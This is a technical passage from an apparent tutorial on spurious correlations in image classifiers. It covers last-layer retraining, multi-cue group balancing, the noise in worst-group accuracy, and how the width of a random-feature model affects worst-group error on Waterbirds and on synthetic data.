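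A classifier that ignored the background in Waterbirds would be equally accurate on landbirds over land and landbirds over water. A gap in accuracy between groups with the same label therefore suggests that the classifier still uses the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report the accuracy of each group before and after DFR. The gap between backgrounds fell from 13.1 to 4.2 points for landbirds and from 23.7 to 2.5 points for waterbirds, so DFR greatly reduced the reliance on the background but did not remove it.

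Le and colleagues' main test was classifying skin lesions in photographs from the ISIC archive as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images show coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. A retraining set balanced across the four groups then has 4 × 60 = 240 images.

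| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, so the rise they report, from 64.4% to 85.8%, is for that group. After the refit, however, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

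Accuracy is now higher on lesions with patches in both classes, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. This is probably because the new layer can tell pasted patches from real ones, since every pasted patch in the retraining set is on a malignant lesion and every real one is on a benign lesion. If the layer had treated all patches as a sign of a benign lesion, accuracy would have been lower on malignant lesions with patches. The ERM results also fit this explanation, because pasted patches made almost no difference to the original network. Anyone who builds a missing group by editing images should therefore edit images of both classes in the same way.

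To see which parts of an image the new layer uses, Le and colleagues drew class activation maps. A ResNet-50 computes each feature as an average over 49 positions in the image. If $f_j(u)$ is the value of feature $j$ at position $u$, the score is

$$w^\top \phi(x) + c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{u}\Big(\sum_j w_j f_j(u)\Big) + c ,$$

and the inner sum shows how much each position contributes. In one of three example images, DFR moved the high values from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the patch still contributed, though less than the lesion.

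They then examined individual features. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches or to the edges of the image. Some of the features with large weights responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise.

Discarding features that measure only the spurious cue can lower worst-group accuracy. Suppose the network supplies the background measure $s$ from the least-squares example and a mixed feature $m = b + s$, where $b$ is the bird measure. The classifier can reach 84% accuracy in every group by recovering $b$ as $m - s$, which requires a negative weight on $s$. If the L1 penalty removes $s$, a waterbird on land has an average score of 1 − 1 = 0, so accuracy is 50% for waterbirds on land and about 98% for waterbirds on water. When a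 gap like this remains, a weaker penalty is worth trying. It would not help with a feature that switches from measuring the lesion to measuring the patch, because no weighted sum can undo the switch unless other features measure the lesion separately.

The maps show that the model still relies somewhat on patches in particular images, but not how common this is. Le and colleagues acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets. A more direct test would compare the model's scores for the same malignant lesion with and without the pasted patch.

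Kirichenko and colleagues might reply that they claimed only that DFR can "significantly reduce the impact of spurious features", and that they found training the whole network still gave the highest shape bias. They could also argue that the skin data fall outside the first of their two conditions for decoding the core cue, a spurious correlation below 100%, because no malignant training image had a patch. This second argument is only partly convincing, because 54% of the benign training images had no patch either, so the network had to use something else to distinguish those from malignant lesions.

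### The core cue is lost before the last layer

If the features lack the core cue, as they seemed to on MNIST-CIFAR at 100% correlation, refitting the last layer on balanced data leaves worst-group accuracy near or below 50% in a two-class task. More retraining data does not help much. Often, though, the features lack only part of the core cue.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage comes from each part of a network. They trained one network on clean data, where the spurious cue carries no information, and one on skewed data, where it nearly always agrees with the label. In a third network, the last layer learned from clean data and all earlier layers from skewed data. The extra error caused by the skew then splits into two parts:

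$$\text{err}_{\text{skewed}} - \text{err}_{\text{clean}} = (\text{err}_{\text{skewed}} - \text{err}_{\text{mixed}}) + (\text{err}_{\text{mixed}} - \text{err}_{\text{clean}}).$$

A better last layer can remove the extra error that comes from the last layer, but not the part that comes from earlier layers. Across three image datasets and four pretrained architectures, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the extra error. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the skew raised the error from 2.1% to 18.2%. About 5 of those 16 percentage points came from earlier layers, mostly the block just before the last layer.

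They also tried the reverse, training the last layer on skewed data and the earlier layers on clean data. This caused almost no extra error on CIFAR-10 or Waterbirds, and at most 17.5% of the full increase on CelebA. Skewed data therefore does less harm in the last layer than in the earlier ones. These figures are only a guide to what DFR can achieve, because they measure average error and the last layer was trained alongside the others instead of afterwards.

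Last-layer retraining can fall much further short of full retraining when the network was trained from random weights. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time, and the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining on images with randomized cues raised it to 71.3% for the whole network and 19.0% for the last layer alone. With a pretrained network and bird photographs, the same comparison gave 98.2% for the whole network and 95.7% for the last layer.

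One possible remedy is to look for the lost cue in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, do this in three steps:

1. Train the network with ERM, then collect the features from all its layers.
2. Fit a linear layer to all of them on group-balanced data, with a penalty that removes whole features, and keep only the features with the largest weights.
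3. Fit a new linear layer to the selected features on group-balanced validation data.

The penalty is a group lasso, $\lambda\sum_j \lVert W_j \rVert_2$, where $W_j$ holds the weights from feature $j$ to all the classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column is for retraining only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. HAM10000 is another set of skin-lesion images.

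| Dataset | DFR | Features from all layers | Scales and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% | 85.5% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% | 69.7% | 53.6% |

The evidence that this recovers a lost cue is weak. The gain on CelebA only raises the result to about the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer alone. The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell. Most of the selected features came from late layers. A linear classifier can use an early layer only if the cue is linearly readable there, and early layers mostly represent simple patterns such as edges and colours.

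Retraining an earlier layer can create features that no layer produced before. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of layers at a time, starting from its trained weights and freezing the rest. On balanced data from Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining the last layer worked best, reaching 89.9% and 86.2%, compared with 88.0% and 82.2% for retraining the whole network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, retraining the first block worked best, reaching 82.8%, compared with 79.9% for the whole network.

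The last layer cannot always compensate. For example, if every ReLU unit receives a positive input during training and all these inputs then change sign, every unit outputs zero, so no last layer can distinguish any two images. Reversing the signs of the first layer's weights restores the original features exactly.

Lee and colleagues also damaged trained networks by adding noise to the weights of one part. When they damaged the block just before the last layer, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.1%, while retraining the last layer reached only 62.0%. This suggests that if retraining an earlier block on the same balanced data clearly beats retraining the last layer, the problem is probably in the features. Checking this takes one training run per block, and because a block has more weights than the last layer, retraining it is more likely to overfit when the balanced set is small.

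### Balancing one cue leaves another

Group balancing removes a cue's advantage only if someone has identified the cue. Alavi shows how removing one cue can make the classifier do worse on a particular group even as its worst case improves. In a model where the cues are independent given the label, logistic regression assigns a strength of $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ to a cue that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$. The score for the correct label is the strength of the core cue, plus the strengths of the spurious cues that agree with the label, minus the strengths of those that conflict with it.

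For example, suppose the bird measure agrees with the label 94% of the time, the background 95%, and a watermark 90%. Their strengths are 2.75, 2.94 and 2.20. The table shows the scores for images where the bird measure is right. A negative score means a wrong answer. Removing a cue means making it independent of the label in the retraining data.

| Group | Nothing removed | Watermark removed | Background removed |
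|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 7.89 | 5.70 | 4.95 |
| Only watermark conflicts | 3.50 | 5.70 | 0.55 |
| Only background conflicts | 2.00 | −0.19 | 4.95 |
| Both cues conflict | −2.39 | −0.19 | 0.55 |

Removing the watermark makes the classifier fail on images where only the background conflicts, because the watermark no longer offsets the background's unchanged weight. Removing the background fixes every group even though the classifier still uses the watermark, because the core cue is stronger than the watermark alone.

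Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background conflicted, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Removing both cues brought worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. These experiments retrained the whole network, but results from a linear probe on frozen features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, also changed in the predicted directions.

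The effect can be large. With eight artificial cues, removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only the other cues conflicted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, says networks may also come to rely more on the remaining cues. How cues interact in trained networks is still unclear. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that adding a weak cue may make a transformer rely less on a strong one.

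One can detect a leftover cue by randomizing it in test images and measuring how much the scores change. Counting changed predictions is less reliable. With eight cues, changing one rarely altered the prediction because the others still determined it. A test based on changed predictions therefore found no cues in three of five runs, but a test based on scores found all eight.

If the cues are known, the obvious remedy is to balance every combination of them. UrbanCars, a benchmark of composite images, has two spurious cues, the background and an object beside the car. Two binary cues and two classes make eight groups. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the object agrees with the car's class 95% of the time. In Alavi's experiments, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 86.9%. The drawback is again that every extra cue makes the groups smaller.

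Editing images to randomize the cues avoids the need for rare examples. This reached 94.1% on UrbanCars with exact edits, but only 72.0% with edits made by a generative model. On the benchmarks tested, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

Edits that accidentally change the core cue do more harm. If a fraction $\delta$ of the edits do this, and the core cue is right with probability $p$, every group stays correct in the model only if

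$$\delta < \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1},$$

where $R$ is the total strength of the remaining spurious cues and $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$. In the example above, the limit is 4.5% if the watermark remains and 50% if no spurious cue remains. On the watermarked Waterbirds images with only the background removed, a 5% rate of edits that swapped the bird lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

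### The score misleads

Worst-group accuracy often depends on very few images. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, this is about 2.4 points at 88% accuracy, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 93%. Averaging over several training runs does not remove this error, because every run is evaluated on the same test images. On CelebA, DFR's 88.3% and group DRO's 88.9% differ by about one image.

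When two models are tested on the same $n$ images, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the images where exactly one of them is right. If model A alone is right on $a$ images and model B alone on $b$, the difference is $(a-b)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{a+b}/n$. With $a = 12$, $b = 8$ and $n = 180$, model A leads by 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5, so the lead is too small to show that A is better.

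Taking the minimum over groups also biases the score downwards, because it tends to select a group whose measured accuracy is low by chance. The UrbanCars test set has 1,000 images, or 125 per group if the eight groups are equal. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% in every group would then have an expected worst-group accuracy of about 86%. Two benchmarks with different numbers of groups can therefore give different scores to equally robust classifiers.

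Wrong test labels limit the score too. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain incorrect labels, though they use the uncorrected ones. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a group's labels were wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ would have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon .$$

With 2% of labels wrong, a perfect classifier would score 98%, and one with 96% true accuracy would score 94.2%. Small differences between the best Waterbirds results may therefore reflect label errors, and it helps to inspect the misclassified images. The accuracy gap between backgrounds is more reliable than the score. Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the bird's label, so wrong labels should be about equally common on land and water.

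Using the same images to choose settings and report the result also inflates the score. If 20 settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2.4 points, the best would appear about 4.5 points better than it is. The real inflation is smaller, because models with different settings tend to misclassify the same images. Kirichenko and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing DFR's penalty on validation images. On CelebA, however, that choice depends on only about 91 blond men, so small differences between penalties are mostly noise.

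### Checks before trusting a retrained model

1. Set aside test images that play no part in training, refitting or choosing settings.
2. Divide them by label and by every suspected cue, and calculate a standard error for each group.
3. Find the worst group again after the refit, since it may have changed.
4. Compare groups that share a label. If a gap remains, change the cue in individual images and measure how the scores move.
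5. If accuracy is low even without such gaps, retrain an earlier block on the same balanced data to see whether the features are at fault.
6. Compare every group before and after the refit to find any that became worse, and look for another cue that might explain it.
7. Inspect the remaining errors for wrong labels.

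## Building a random-feature model of chosen width

Last-layer retraining uses a fixed number of features, set by the network's architecture (2,048 for a ResNet-50). Measuring how model size affects worst-group accuracy requires changing that number and keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do in a trained network. Training adjusts every layer, so a network twice as wide also computes different features. If its worst-group accuracy drops, the cause could be the extra capacity or the changed features.

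Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) describe further complications in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. The result of training a small network depends heavily on its random starting weights, so a larger network sometimes fits the training data worse than a smaller one. People also tend to stop training once accuracy on held-out data stops improving, which hides part of the effect of size. To get a smooth curve for small networks, Belkin and colleagues started each one from the trained weights of a smaller one. They could still set the size only coarsely, because each extra hidden unit in their network for handwritten digits added 795 weights.

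Fitting a linear classifier directly to the inputs avoids these problems, but the classifier has one weight per input. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) points out that the effect of adding weights therefore can't be separated from the effect of adding inputs.

A random-feature model gets around both difficulties. It multiplies the input $x$ by a random matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, sets negative results to zero, and fits a linear classifier to the $m$ numbers that come out:

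$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad \text{score} = w^\top z + c .$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $c$, while $W$ keeps its random values. The input is the same at every width, so $m$ can take any value.

The ReLU is essential because it lets the classifier fit patterns that no weighted sum of the inputs can. Without it, the score would be $w^\top W x + c = (W^\top w)^\top x + c$, which is a weighted sum of the original inputs, and extra rows would add nothing once $m$ reached the number of inputs. For example, no linear score in $x$ correctly classifies three points at $x = -1$, 0 and 1 with labels +, − and +. In one dimension, a row of length 1 is either 1 or −1, so the possible random features are ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$). The score ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$) − 0.5 equals 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 at the three points, so its sign matches all three labels.

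### From fast kernels to double descent

Random features began as a way to save computing time. A kernel machine classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples, measured by a function $k(x, x')$ called the kernel. This is flexible but slow on large datasets, because each prediction may require a comparison with much of the training set. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the kernel with a list of random features $z(x)$, chosen so that

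$$z(x)^\top z(x') \approx k(x, x') .$$

Their main version used the cosines and sines of random weighted sums of the inputs. A linear model on these features approximates the kernel machine. On a dataset of 32,000 examples, 500 random features gave an error of 14.9% after 9 seconds, while an exact kernel machine took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. The approximation was worse on a larger dataset of forest types, where 5,000 features gave 11.6% error, compared with 2.2% for the exact method.

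Random features save time only when there are far fewer of them than training examples, so few people had a reason to use more. Belkin and colleagues tried both fewer and more features than examples, fitting the models to 10,000 handwritten digits by least squares. Where several sets of weights fitted equally well, they took the one with the smallest sum of squares. As they added features, test error first fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model's predictions were useless. This is the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough weights to fit every training example. Beyond it, test error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent and found it again with random ReLU features whose weight vectors were drawn from the unit sphere, the construction used below.

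A small example shows why models perform so badly at the threshold. Suppose there are two training points, with target scores +1 and −1, and two random features. The features are 1 and 0.9 on the first point, and 0.9 and 0.8 on the second. The only weights that produce the target scores are −170 and 190. If the second feature of a new point changes by 0.01, its score changes by 1.9, which is almost the whole distance between the two target scores.

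With a third feature that equals 0.2 on the first point and 0.9 on the second, many sets of weights fit both points. The set with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.82, 0.78 and −2.63. The same change of 0.01 in the second feature now moves the score by less than 0.01. When there are more features than points, choosing a solution with small weights makes the score less sensitive to small changes.

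Mei and Montanari derived an exact formula for the test error of least squares on random features, with a squared penalty on the fitted weights. They describe this model as a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. The formula applies in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, features and training examples grow in fixed proportion. With a very small penalty, test error peaks where the number of features equals the number of examples, even if the labels contain no noise. For any fixed penalty, the lowest error comes from models with far more features than examples. With the best penalty for each width, the peak disappears and test error falls steadily as width grows.

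These results suggest that wider models have lower average error, but they do not show whether wider models also do better on the worst group.

### The recipe for Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used random features to test this on Waterbirds. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run every image through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and store the 512 numbers that would enter its last layer. Do not train this network on Waterbirds.
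2. Choose a width $m$, and draw each of the $m$ rows of $W$ uniformly from the unit sphere in 512 dimensions. An easy way to do this is to draw 512 independent normal numbers and divide them by the length of the resulting vector.
3. Compute $z_i = \text{ReLU}(Wx_i)$ for every image $i$.
4. Fit logistic regression to the $z_i$ on the whole training set, with upweighting.
5. Record the training and test error of each group, then repeat for other widths from 1 to 10,000.

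With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, step 4 minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + c)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the training share of image $i$'s group. Sagawa and colleagues describe the fit as unregularized, but they set $\lambda = 10^{-9}$ for numerical stability. With no penalty at all, the problem has no solution once the model can fit every point, because doubling all the weights then always lowers the loss. They used the scikit-learn software, whose setting $C$ equals $1/(n\lambda)$, or about 209,000 for the 4,795 training images.

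The length of the rows hardly matters, because multiplying a row by a positive number multiplies its feature by the same number, and the fit can undo this by changing one weight. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) filled $W$ with normal random numbers without rescaling the rows. The lengths of such rows vary by only about 3% in 512 dimensions, so the features are almost the same as those of Sagawa and colleagues, apart from a common scale.

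The parameter counts for 512 input features are:

| Width $m$ | Fixed entries in $W$ | Trained weights | Trained weights per training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 90 | 46,080 | 90 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 512,000 | 1,000 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 5,120,000 | 10,000 | 2.09 |

Only the trained weights count towards width, because the entries of $W$ cannot adapt to the labels. At $m = 90$ the model has one trained weight for every 53 images and cannot fit them all. Training $W$ as well would give the same network 46,170 trained weights, nearly ten per image.

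### Making the widths comparable

A comparison between widths is informative only if everything else stays the same, including the images, stored features, group weights, solver and stopping rule. The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Solvers limit the number of steps, and if wide models reach that limit before they converge, the sweep compares converged fits with unconverged ones.

With $\lambda$ fixed, the strength of the penalty depends on the number of features. Duplicating every feature and halving every weight leaves the scores unchanged but halves the sum of squared weights, and so halves the penalty. Mei and Montanari cancel this effect by multiplying their penalty by the number of features. The difference is negligible at $\lambda = 10^{-9}$, but it matters for sweeps with a strong penalty.

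Each width also needs several draws of $W$. A model with few features depends on which directions were drawn, so a single draw cannot show whether a bump in the curve comes from the width or from chance. Veldanda and colleagues averaged over 10 runs at each width. Belkin and colleagues reported single runs for their random features because the results hardly varied, but they were measuring average error on large test sets, whereas worst-group error is measured on fewer images and is noisier.

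Drawing a single matrix with 10,000 rows and using its first $m$ rows for width $m$ removes some of the noise. Each wider model then contains all the narrower ones, so the lowest achievable training loss cannot rise as $m$ grows. Repeating the sweep with new matrices shows how much the curve depends on the draw.

The interpolation threshold is the smallest width at which training error reaches zero. In the least-squares theory it equals the number of training examples, because the model has to match every target value exactly. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of the boundary, so it needs fewer features. With random labels, about half as many features as examples would be enough, or roughly 2,400 on Waterbirds. Real labels follow a pattern, which lowers the number further.

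Most people read the threshold off a plot of training error against width. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, put it at about 1,000 features in this way, and Veldanda and colleagues at 400, although both used the same dataset and construction. The fitting method is a likely reason for the difference. Veldanda and colleagues took 30,000 small gradient steps on batches of 128 images, and other procedures may stop with a few training images still on the wrong side. A check that does not depend on the fitting method is to ask a linear-programming solver whether any $w$ and $c$ satisfy

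$$y_i (w^\top z_i + c) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every training image } i .$$

If an error-free classifier exists, the model is wide enough. Upweighting doesn't move this threshold, because it changes how much each error counts without affecting whether such a classifier exists.

### The sweep on Waterbirds

With upweighting, the average test error fell as Sagawa and colleagues widened the model, in line with earlier work on double descent. Worst-group error did the opposite:

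| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighted, $m = 90$ | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Upweighted, wide enough to fit every point | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The model that did best on the worst group was therefore a very narrow one that misclassified many training images. The wide models correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but had their highest test error on that group. They had fitted those images using details that did not carry over to new ones.

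The 15.8-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, since each figure has a standard error of at most about 2 points. The position of the minimum is less certain. The 26.6% figure is slightly optimistic because it is the lowest test error on the curve, and a width somewhat above or below 90 might do as well.

Plain ERM had a worst-group error of about 44% at every width, close to random guessing, while its average error fell to 4.2% at 6,000 features. Upweighting therefore reduced worst-group error substantially in the narrow model but barely in the wide ones, where it was still 42.4%.

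In the same set-up, Veldanda and colleagues and Wald and colleagues tested a different remedy, a penalty called MinDiff that discourages a model from giving different scores to waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The penalty made the model's error rates on the two groups more similar below the interpolation threshold, but had little or no effect above it. Veldanda and colleagues explain that a model with no training errors has no gap in training error for the penalty to reduce, which is also why group DRO fails in large networks.

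A model with 90 random features cannot preserve all the information in its 512 inputs. When $m$ is very small, widening the model therefore gives the classifier more information about the image as well as more freedom to fit the data. The high errors for every group at the left end of the curve mostly reflect missing information. Past a few hundred features this effect should fade, and further widening mainly adds capacity.

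### A synthetic version with known cues

Real groups can differ in more than their backgrounds. One group may have more wrong labels, for instance, or birds that are harder to recognize. To rule out such differences, Sagawa and colleagues generated data in which the groups differ only in the label $y$ and the spurious cue $a$, both of which are +1 or −1. Each point has 100 core values and 100 spurious values:

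$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, 100\, I_{100}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, I_{100}) .$$

Every core value is thus $y$ plus noise of variance 100, and every spurious value is $a$ plus noise of variance 1. Of the 3,000 training points, 2,700 are majority points with $a = y$ and 300 are minority points with $a = -y$. Upweighting makes each minority point count nine times as much as a majority point.

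Averaging over 100 values divides the noise variance by 100. The mean of the core values is therefore $y$ plus noise of variance 1, and the mean of the spurious values is $a$ plus noise of variance 0.01. These are the bird measure $b$ and the background measure $s$ from the least-squares example, except that the cue now agrees with the label 90% of the time instead of 95%. A classifier that used only the core mean would misclassify about 16% of every group. One that used only the spurious mean would misclassify 10% of all points, including nearly all minority points.

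Sagawa and colleagues passed the 200 values through a random ReLU layer as before. The best worst-group test error was 28.5%, again in a model too narrow to fit every point. As they widened the model, worst-group error rose and then levelled off at around 55%, while average error fell. Even the best result is well above the 16% that the core mean allows, because the model has to learn which direction matters from noisy examples and a narrow random layer preserves only part of the signal.

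The plateau of 55% is worse than guessing but far below 100%, so the wide models must still make some use of the core values. On a typical minority point, however, the spurious values slightly outweigh them. ERM's worst-group error was above 48% at every width. Its best average error, 9.0% at 9,000 features, was only slightly better than the 10% from copying the spurious cue.

Because the data are artificial, Sagawa and colleagues could change one property at a time and repeat the sweep.

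The researchers removed the spurious signal by setting the mean of the spurious values to zero. They kept the noise, so the inputs had the same number of dimensions but no longer revealed $a$. The lowest worst-group error now came from a model wide enough to fit every point. On these data, therefore, extra width does harm only when there is a spurious cue to use.

**Balancing the groups.** With the majority's share reduced from 90% to 50% and the total kept at 3,000 points, wide models had a lower worst-group error than any of the narrow ones. Larger majorities raised worst-group error at all widths and made widening the model more harmful.

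**Changing the relative noise.** They varied the noise in the spurious values but not in the core values, so that the best possible classifier based on the core cue stayed the same. The ratio of core to spurious noise variance is 100 in the standard data. Narrow models beat wide ones only when this ratio was at least 1, that is, when the spurious values were no noisier than the core values. Raising the ratio hurt the wide models and hardly affected the narrow ones.

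Widening the model raised worst-group error only when the majority was large and the spurious cue was clean enough. It lowered average error in every case, so the rise did not show up there. Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling reverses this pattern, which they attribute to a bias toward solutions that memorize few points.

The controls establish what causes the harm in this dataset, where the model relies on the spurious cue because it is less noisy. They cannot show that the same cause operates in photographs. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a network might instead rely on a spurious cue because it is simpler to compute, as in work on simplicity bias. They did find that worst-group error rose with width in a ResNet-10 trained on CelebA, where all the layers change.

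### Separating width from perfect fit

In the unregularized sweep, the wide models also fit every training point, so either the width or the perfect fit could cause the harm. A stronger penalty can separate the two by stopping a wide model from fitting every point. Sagawa and colleagues fixed the width at 10,000 and varied $\lambda$ from $10^{-9}$ to 100 on both Waterbirds and the synthetic data. The upweighted models had their lowest worst-group error at a strong penalty, with some training points misclassified, whereas average error was lowest with almost no penalty. For ERM, worst-group error remained poor at every penalty strength tested.

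At $\lambda = 10$, wide models appeared to do better than narrow ones on both datasets, at least up to the largest width tested. At $\lambda = 0.1$, wide models still seemed to do better on Waterbirds, but a narrow model did best on the synthetic data. This suggests that the harm comes mostly from fitting every training point, which greater width makes possible. The evidence is imperfect because a constant $\lambda$ becomes a weaker penalty as the model widens. Wide models might do better at $\lambda = 0.1$ if one scaled the penalty with width, as Mei and Montanari do.

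### How the set-up differs from DFR

DFR and the random-feature model both fit logistic regression to frozen features, but they answer different questions:

| | DFR | Random-feature sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and then on Waterbirds | ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet only |
| Features given to the classifier | the network's own 2,048 | 1 to 10,000 random ones, computed from 512 |
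| Data for the fit | balanced subsamples of the validation set | the whole training set, upweighted |
| Penalty | L1, chosen on validation data | almost none |
| What varies | the data | the width |

The extractor was never trained on Waterbirds, so that dataset's correlation between birds and backgrounds cannot have shaped its features. The features also cannot have shifted in response to the particular minority images in the training set. When an extractor is trained on the dataset, such a shift is the likely reason DFR works better on held-out data. Any reliance on the background here comes from how the linear classifier combines the features.

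The random layer adds no information either. Each random feature is a fixed function of the same 512 numbers, so two images with identical ResNet-18 features get identical random features at every width. The layer only gives the linear classifier more ways to combine those numbers, which lets it fit more training points.

The sweep is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy achievable on Waterbirds. Its best model classifies 73.4% of the worst group correctly, compared with 92.9% for DFR and 88.2% for a balanced probe on a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet. The two higher figures come from a larger extractor and balanced validation data, so the gap is weak evidence about random features. Comparing widths within the sweep is more useful because the extractor and data stay the same.

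## Why width hurts under upweighting and helps after subsampling

In the Waterbirds sweep, upweighting greatly reduced worst-group error at a width of 90, but barely reduced it once the model was wide enough to fit every training image. This is because group weights lose their effect when a model can classify all of its training points correctly. Many linear classifiers can then fit the data, and training without a penalty tends towards one of them in particular, which may rely heavily on the spurious cue.

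### How the group weights lose their effect

Let $z = y(w^\top x + c)$ be the margin of an example, which is positive when the classifier is right. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight $\omega$ gives

$$\omega e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln \omega)},$$

so a weight has the same effect as subtracting $\ln\omega$ from the margin. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land weighs 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and $\ln 62 \approx 4.1$. That is a large difference while margins are around 1. But if the training points are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets them all right, training without a penalty keeps scaling up the weights. The margins then grow without limit, and a difference of 4.1 becomes negligible.

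An example with two points shows how the effect of upweighting shrinks as the slope grows. The majority example has label −1 and is at $x = -1$. The minority example has label +1, is at $x = 1$, and has a weight of 9. At slope $w$, the bias that minimizes the exponential loss is $c = \tfrac12 \ln 9 \approx 1.1$, which puts the boundary at $-1.1/w$. At a slope of 5, the boundary is at −0.22, farther from the minority example than from the majority example. At a slope of 20, it is at −0.055, and as the slope goes to infinity, it approaches the midpoint between the points, where it would be without weights.

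The same happens in any number of dimensions. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie showed in 2004 that the L2-penalized solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent without a penalty converges to the same classifier, up to scale. Neither limit depends on the example weights, as long as all the weights are positive.

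However, convergence is very slow. In the two-point example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reaches a slope of 5 after about 2,500 steps and a slope of 20 after about 8 billion. Hill and colleagues found that retrained last layers were still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual training. Long training therefore moves a model toward the limit, but may end before the model gets there.

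Weights can therefore still help a model whose training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network distinguished the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all of them by step 70.

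To explain this, they analysed a simplified model in which each example's features are free to take any value. The time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to the strength of that distinction in the label matrix. If common classes are $R$ times as large as rare ones, the distinction between two common classes is about $\sqrt{R}$ times as strong as the one between two rare classes. With $R = 10$, the rare pair takes about 3.2 times as long to learn. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size remove this delay, but training reaches the same solution with or without them. The analysis concerns rare classes and features that can change, so it is only indirect evidence about rare groups and frozen features.

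### What it costs to memorize a point

The limit on its own does not explain why the wide models fail on minority groups, since a maximum-margin classifier could in principle use the bird. What matters is which of the classifiers that fit the data has the largest margin. If we scale the weights so that every training point has a margin of at least 1, the nearest point lies $1/\lVert w\rVert$ or more from the boundary. Maximizing the distance is then the same as minimizing the norm $\lVert w \rVert$:

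$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w^\top x_i + c) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training point } i .$$

A classifier that applies one simple rule to all points needs only a few large weights. A wide model can correct each training point that the rule misclassifies by using details specific to that point, which Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call memorizing. Each correction adds to the norm of the weights, so the solution with the smallest norm tends to use the rule that leaves the fewest points to memorize.

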